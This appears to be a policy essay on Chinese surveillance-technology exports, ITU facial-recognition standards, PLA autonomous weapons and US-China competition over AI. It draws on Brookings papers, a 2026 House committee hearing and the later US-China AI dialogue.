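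Beraja and colleagues trace China's advantage as a supplier to police contracts at home. Companies that won these contracts got access to government data, such as street-camera video, to train their software, and they became more likely to export. Repression in China can therefore make Chinese companies more competitive abroad even if nobody in Beijing plans to spread authoritarian rule.

In 2020, Greitens found almost no rigorous evidence on what the systems do once they are installed. Carter and Carter (2025) later provided some in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*. They used a weighted mix of similar countries to estimate how much digital repression countries would have had without Huawei's technology. They found that Huawei transfers made digital repression easier in autocracies. They found no effect in democracies, which they attributed to privacy laws, institutions that punish violations,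 and civil society.

A democracy that buys a Chinese surveillance system relies on its legal protections staying in force for as long as the equipment is in use. Two of Peterson and Hoffman's examples illustrate this. Huawei gave the French city of Valenciennes 240 facial-recognition cameras in 2017, but French law bans real-time facial recognition, so the city does not use all of their capabilities. In Myanmar, where the capital has 335 cameras bought from Huawei, the military junta removed the protections against warrantless surveillance.

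Greitens's later work, done outside the Global China project, treats the technology as one part of a wider Chinese effort. *China's Authoritarian Exports*, a Strauss Center report she published with Rana Siu Inboden and Adam Klein in July 2025, covers surveillance exports and other forms of authoritarian control. The center, at the University of Texas, has also publicized a 2026 count she co-authored, which found that China had signed at least 205 police and security agreements since 2006. She told the commission in 2025 that Beijing would export "the tools of authoritarianism" where that gave it an advantage, but was unlikely to impose a single model. She was more worried than in her 2020 paper, but did not go so far as to claim that China wants to remake other governments in its own image.

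### From Chinese committees to the ITU

A technical standard can affect the market for longer than any single sale. If a police force's tender requires cameras to meet a specification that Chinese companies wrote, those companies have an advantage and competitors have to redesign their products. None of the twelve technology papers from April 2020 was mainly about standards, but Greitens devoted part of hers to them.

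Greitens described how the Chinese government first brings ministries and large technology companies together in domestic groups to work out Chinese standards for fields such as 5G and AI. Chinese delegates then promote those standards in international bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency where states and companies agree on telecommunications standards. According to a 2019 Financial Times report that Greitens cites, Chinese companies had made every submission to the ITU on surveillance technology since 2016, and half of the proposals had been approved.

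Peterson and Hoffman report that China Mobile, China Telecom, Dahua and ZTE proposed texts very similar to Chinese domestic standards. The texts went beyond technical matters and recommended uses for facial recognition, including police use in public places, checking employees' attendance, and comparing library visitors' faces with a list of fugitives. Some Chinese domestic standards also call for software that detects ethnicity, but Peterson and Hoffman do not show that this reached the ITU.

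Submissions are proposals that other members can amend or reject, and an approved ITU standard is voluntary unless a government writes it into law or a buyer puts it into a contract. If only one country's companies submit proposals, their share is 100% even if the texts matter little. The approval rate is more informative, but it doesn't measure whether anyone uses the standards. Evidence of influence would be police tenders that cite the standards, or foreign companies changing their products to comply.

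Peterson and Hoffman believed that countries across Africa, Asia and the Middle East were already widely adopting the Chinese standards. They cite a December 2019 newspaper story about leaked documents, which is thin support for such a broad claim. Their explanation for the lack of competition is more convincing. Taking part in standards work can cost $300,000 a year for each engineer, and a company that expects few sales from a facial-recognition standard has little reason to pay. They wanted Washington and its partners to subsidize companies that would write alternatives.

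### Lock-in and lost leverage

Standards can also spread through equipment. In *Navigating the U.S.-China 5G competition*, another of the project's April 2020 papers, Turner Lee (2020) predicted that whichever country dominated 5G would lead in standard-setting, patents and the global supply chain. She blamed slow American progress partly on outdated regulation and a shortage of commercial radio spectrum. A phone company that has built its network around one supplier will find it expensive to switch, a problem economists call lock-in. Lock-in matters for surveillance because 5G can carry pictures from street cameras to the computers that analyze them. In Malta, Huawei had both a Safe City partnership and a 5G project.

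Standards can also influence deployment. Companies had agreed on the basic 5G standards by 2018, before most countries had a 5G network, so early deployment alone cannot explain who wrote them.

In the 2021 exchange that Hass and colleagues convened, Meserole accepted Greitens's evidence and said the fear that China was exporting its model of government was "to some extent" misplaced. He was now more worried that every Chinese sale reduces the leverage the United States and Europe have, as suppliers, to insist on democratic rules for surveillance technology. This is plausible, but Western governments have not always used that leverage. Peterson and Hoffman recall that Muammar Gaddafi's security agents spied on Libyan journalists with French technology, and that Bahrain probably used a German company's products to intercept activists' messages.

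Sisson argued that if Chinese systems bring growth and popular satisfaction, governments will find the deals hard to leave, and societies may get used to weak privacy and restricted information. A later leader could then exploit that acceptance. Carter and Carter's result for democracies is mildly reassuring on this point, but habituation would take a long time to show up in the data. Brandt concluded from Greitens's finding on regime type that if democracies buy the technology as readily as autocracies do, being a democracy does not protect a country against its spread.

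### Washington's response

Most American measures have targeted suppliers. In October 2019 the Commerce Department put Hikvision and Dahua on its Entity List for their role in repression in Xinjiang, restricting what American companies can sell them. The State Department issued nonbinding guidance on surveillance exports in 2020, and the White House announced bans on investment in certain Chinese companies in 2021. As with chip controls, much of the pressure came from China's reliance on American hardware. Peterson and Hoffman could not tell whether the pressure was working, because supply chains were opaque and thousands of Chinese surveillance companies were not on the list. In late 2025 Democrats on the House China committee were still warning about American technology in China's surveillance system, according to Biometric Update's *Report finds US technology still flowing into China's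 surveillance system*.

Greitens supported export controls and sanctions, but also wanted Washington to help weaker democracies write legal safeguards and to offer buyers a better alternative. Kerry argued in 2021 that the United States should set an example by passing a national privacy law, which every other liberal democracy already had. Sisson pointed out that no country had yet offered poorer nations digital technology on the scale of China's program.

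US policy has since moved some way toward these proposals. In its National Standards Strategy of May 2023, the Biden administration promised more research funding, wider participation in standards bodies and a larger trained workforce. The second Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, proposed exporting complete packages of American AI to allies and complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape international standards for facial recognition. But American industry had made similar requests. Of 15 industry groups that answered a government inquiry before the 2023 strategy, 12 asked for subsidies to take part in standards work.

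Others seem to have repeated Greitens's figure of 80 countries more widely than her argument. In testimony in May 2023, the Washington think tank CNAS (2023) used the same figure when describing how China's model of digital authoritarianism was spreading, partly because the Communist Party promoted it. Greitens had treated that as an open question in her paper.

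## What China wants from AI

The Chinese state uses AI in police platforms, and its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), want to use it in other ways. Kania (2020) reviewed the public evidence on these military uses in *"AI weapons" in Chinese military innovation*, part of the project's April 2020 set.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Since at least 2011, the PLA's official dictionary has defined an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Kania found plenty of research but no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully fits this definition. The PLA did have some similar weapons. Chinese engineers had worked for years on missiles that recognize their targets, and the army had reportedly converted old tanks to run by remote control or partly on their own.

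The finding of "no direct evidence" is weak, as Kania more or less admits. A remotely piloted drone looks the same as an autonomous one, Chinese state media may deliberately mislead, and she thought the PLA's capabilities very likely went well beyond what public sources show. Her paper is also more than six years old, so it is best read as a baseline.

She expected the PLA to have trouble turning research into working weapons. It had to test them, train people to use them and work out what they were for, all without recent experience of war. It was also short of experienced engineers and specialized AI chips. She worried that a military in a hurry to catch up might deploy weapons that were unsafe or unreliable in combat. But she saw no clear evidence that the PLA was keener than other militaries to take humans out of decisions. The Communist Party insists on absolute command of the army,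 and leaders who are reluctant to give control to their own officers may be even more reluctant to give it to machines.

China's diplomats have meanwhile called for a ban. At a UN meeting in April 2018 they proposed to prohibit the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, which they described by five characteristics:

1. The weapon is lethal.
2. No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
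3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills indiscriminately, whatever the conditions or targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected.

Hardly any weapon would qualify if it had to meet all five conditions. A drone might fly to an area, find enemy radars and dive into them without human approval. It would still fail the third condition if its operator could call it back, the fourth if it attacked only radars, and the fifth if its software stayed as the factory installed it.

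China was offering to give up a weapon that nobody could switch off, and Kania noted that no military seemed interested in one. Militaries already have reasons to avoid the weapon China described, since the law of armed conflict forbids indiscriminate attacks and an enemy could feed false data to a weapon that learns in battle.

The US definition is much wider. Under Defense Department Directive 3000.09, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further human action, so the imaginary drone would count. The directive regulates such weapons but does not ban them, so the American position is not necessarily more restrictive in practice, but it at least covers weapons that armies build. Kania knew of no Chinese equivalent to the directive. The PLA's own dictionary entry is closer to the American definition than to the one China's diplomats gave the UN,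 which supports her view that Beijing wanted credit for backing a ban without limiting its own choices.

China's position on autonomous weapons at the UN contrasts with what its companies reportedly sell abroad. In October 2019 China told the UN that a binding treaty was necessary to prevent "automated killing by machines." A month later the US defense secretary, Mark Esper, said Chinese companies were selling drones to the Middle East that they advertised as fully autonomous. By Kania's count, Chinese companies had made over 90% of armed drone sales.

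### Chan's account of civilian AI

Kyle Chan thinks Americans misread what China wants from AI outside the military. He set out this view in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* in March 2026, and again in his testimony of 16 April to the House select committee. Both came from Brookings' China Center, not from the project. In the center's newsletter, *The race to AGI, the US and China's strategic calm, and more* (2026), the project's name appears on another item but not on Chan's article. Brookings does list Chan, with Hass, Jacqueline Deal, Yingyi Ma and Miles Yu, on the project's item of 17 November 2026.

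Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology they can spread through factories, hospitals, schools, laboratories and government offices, and are not aiming for AGI. The national "AI Plus" program exists to spread AI in this way. In June, on the Brookings podcast with Hass and Edelman, he called the policymakers "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled." He compared their approach to the way China earlier treated computers and the internet.

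Chan describes Chinese companies as competing on three things besides raw capability. The first is efficiency. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts," a design in which only part of the model processes each piece of text, so a large model can be fairly cheap to run. Chinese labs also rely heavily on quantization, storing a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. In the March article, Chan wrote that Alibaba's models could halve memory use this way without losing performance. He was more careful in his testimony, where he mentioned research that found extreme quantization makes models worse.

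Chinese companies also compete for users, mostly by releasing open-weight models and charging for services around them. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Airbnb's chief executive has said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

The last is putting AI into machines. Unitree, a Chinese robot maker, said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Robotics is a priority in China's latest five-year plan and for a new $138 billion state venture fund. Chan accepts that Waymo and Tesla lead in self-driving technology and that American companies make some of the best software for robots. But he expects China to be better at mass-producing robots because it already makes the batteries, sensors and motors.

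Chan attributes this pattern partly to policy and partly to necessity. Four American companies, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, planned to spend $650 billion on AI in 2026. Alibaba, one of the largest Chinese investors, planned about $53 billion over three years. American export controls also keep Chinese companies from getting the best chips.

The point about necessity is a problem for Chan's argument, because a lab that badly wanted AGI but could not get enough chips would also work hard on efficiency. The companies' behavior is therefore weak evidence of their aims. Chan names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to his rule that Chinese firms say little about AGI. These exceptions are awkward for his argument because DeepSeek and Alibaba make the models he uses as his main examples of Chinese success.

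His case is stronger for the government. After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports of it to help China's own chipmakers. A government that expected a race to AGI to be over in a year or two, and to decide everything, would probably have taken the chips. Beijing might still want AGI eventually and think that a domestic chip industry is the safer way to get there.

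### The case that there is one race

The other two witnesses at the hearing disagreed with much of this. Alperovitch (2026), chair of the Washington think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, argued in *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* that whoever has the best models and infrastructure will probably "win not just the AI race itself but the 21st Century." He holds that computing power decides the contest, and that talent, data and money do not hold either country back.

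His most important argument is about recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems begin to speed up their own development significantly. In the first country to reach it, each improvement would speed up the next, and the other country might never catch up. If that is right, it matters little that China has more robots or more downloads in the meantime, and Beijing could lose the race even if it doesn't think it is in one.

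Chan does not answer this directly in his testimony. He says that the country that best turns AI into broad economic and social gains will win in the long run, which assumes that the follower will still be able to compete by then. Edelman came closer to an answer on the podcast. He doubted that AGI would arrive at a single identifiable moment and thought that power would come from spreading AI through the economy. But the advantage Alperovitch describes could build up gradually, without such a moment.

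Alperovitch's claim about money is less convincing. He quotes Liang as saying that DeepSeek's problem had never been funding but the embargo on high-end chips. This is good evidence about DeepSeek but weaker evidence about companies that would need to match $650 billion of American spending in one year. Chan lists scarce capital alongside scarce chips as a constraint on Chinese labs. If money is also short, the export controls achieve less, because Chinese labs would stay behind in computing power even without them.

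Mahmood (2026), in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, focused on copying. He directs AI policy at the America First Policy Institute, which supports President Trump's AI agenda. He described "distillation," in which a developer sends huge numbers of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, reported more than 16 million such exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to the Chinese company MiniMax.

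Mahmood says Chinese AI is "largely founded" on distillation, and he thinks this may explain why Chinese models stay a steady few months behind. He reasons that labs working independently would sometimes jump ahead and sometimes fall back, while labs that copy can only follow. Other things could also produce a steady lag. Chinese labs read the same published research as everyone else but have less computing power to act on it. Mahmood concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI. Chan agrees that the copying is serious and that governments and companies should stop it, but he doubts that it explains most of China's progress, because Chinese labs publish real innovations that American researchers recognize.

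Mahmood also told the committee that Iran had attacked American forces with weapons "powered by Chinese AI technology." The headline of the Washington Post story he cites is about Chinese firms marketing intelligence on US forces. Selling information about troop locations is serious, but it is quite different from supplying an AI weapon in Kania's sense.

Some of the people who describe an AI race stand to gain from the idea. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Palantir and Scale AI, two American technology companies, pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget to counter China and won lucrative government contracts. Edelman thought American officials often used the race to justify policies after the fact. In China, he said, the idea more genuinely shaped politics and the economy, which doesn't fit well with Chan's account. This doesn't refute Alperovitch,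 since companies can profit from a true claim.

### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap differ partly because some measure time and others measure scores. Mahmood cited a January 2026 finding by Epoch AI, a research group, that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. *AI Competition with China Continues to Heat Up* (Rosen 2026) reported a Stanford finding that Anthropic's top model led its Chinese counterpart by only 2.7%. The two findings are compatible, because a small difference in scores may still take months to make up.

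More recent figures suggest the gap is still a matter of months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), Epoch AI found a larger gap for cybersecurity.

These numbers give both sides some support. Chinese labs have kept close with far less computing power, which is hard to reconcile with Alperovitch's claim that "it all comes down to compute." But they are clearly building frontier models as well as models for factories, so the two countries are competing in at least one race. How much a three-month lead matters depends on whether AI progress compounds through self-improvement. If it does, as Alperovitch expects, three months could be decisive. If it doesn't, the lead may matter little,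 since a company might take that long to choose a supplier.

Chan's adoption figures count downloads, which leaves out most of the American competition because most of the best American models are closed and can't be downloaded. Chan says that American companies earn far more from their models. The downloads do show that many developers will accept a slightly weaker model if it is cheap. Edelman said companies had told him privately that they were uncomfortable with Chinese models but would use them at 5% of the price.

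### How the committee received him

Chan's main argument seems to have made little impression. No member takes up the idea of several races in the account that Select Committee Democrats (2026) published of their questions. André Carson called AI a defining race, and Greg Stanton said that ever more powerful chips would decide who wins it. The Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, wanted the United States to keep a "decisive lead." Rosen, who attended the hearing, quoted Moolenaar and the other two witnesses in his article but did not mention Chan.

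Members were more interested in Chan's views on particular policies. Ro Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, asked whether distillation was the most significant way China would illicitly acquire advanced AI. Chan called it a major issue but said access to computing power was "up there" too. He also agreed with Mahmood that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation mattered for safety. Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models* quoted his remark that export controls were no panacea but had "bought us some time." The committee already believed in the controls, so it could accept that remark without changing its view of the race.

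### Talking to Beijing

Kania argued in 2020 that Washington should talk to the PLA about military AI even while competing with it, to prevent accidents and stop each side from assuming the worst. She wanted the two militaries to discuss how they test complex systems, starting with unofficial talks among experts, known as Track 2, before moving to official ones. She also wanted the Pentagon to be careful about announcing new weapons programs, since earlier announcements may have led China to redouble its own efforts. The two recommendations are consistent if the Pentagon is open about its safety practices and discreet about its capabilities.

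Edelman gave an example of what such talks might prevent. An air-defense system that uses some AI shoots down a plane, and nobody can explain why. Each side already suspects the other of using unreliable technology, and leaders have less time than before to find out what happened. People also tend to trust a machine's judgment over their own. He thought this more conventional danger deserved attention alongside the "killer robot."

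Unofficial talks seem to have helped Presidents Biden and Xi reach their November 2024 affirmation that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* attributes it to some politically risky diplomacy and years of halting dialogue that people outside government kept going when there were no formal talks.

Chan argued for cooperation on civilian AI systems because someone planning an attack could split the work between American and Chinese models, so that no single company would see enough to become suspicious. He proposed common safety protocols and a way for the two countries to share information about suspicious use, though he expected low trust to make this hard.

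The governments have since agreed to something similar in outline. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due by November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, reported that they would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

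The two governments used different terms for AI when describing the dialogue. According to the White House, both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term. *Urgent* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, called it artificial intelligence. The difference is minor, but it fits Chan's claim that the two capitals think about AI differently.

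According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither government explained how this would work. Limiting the agreement to "major" decisions could exclude most of the weapons in Kania's paper, such as a missile that picks its own target after launch. Compliance would also be hard to check, because neither side can tell from the outside how much the other's drones decide for themselves.
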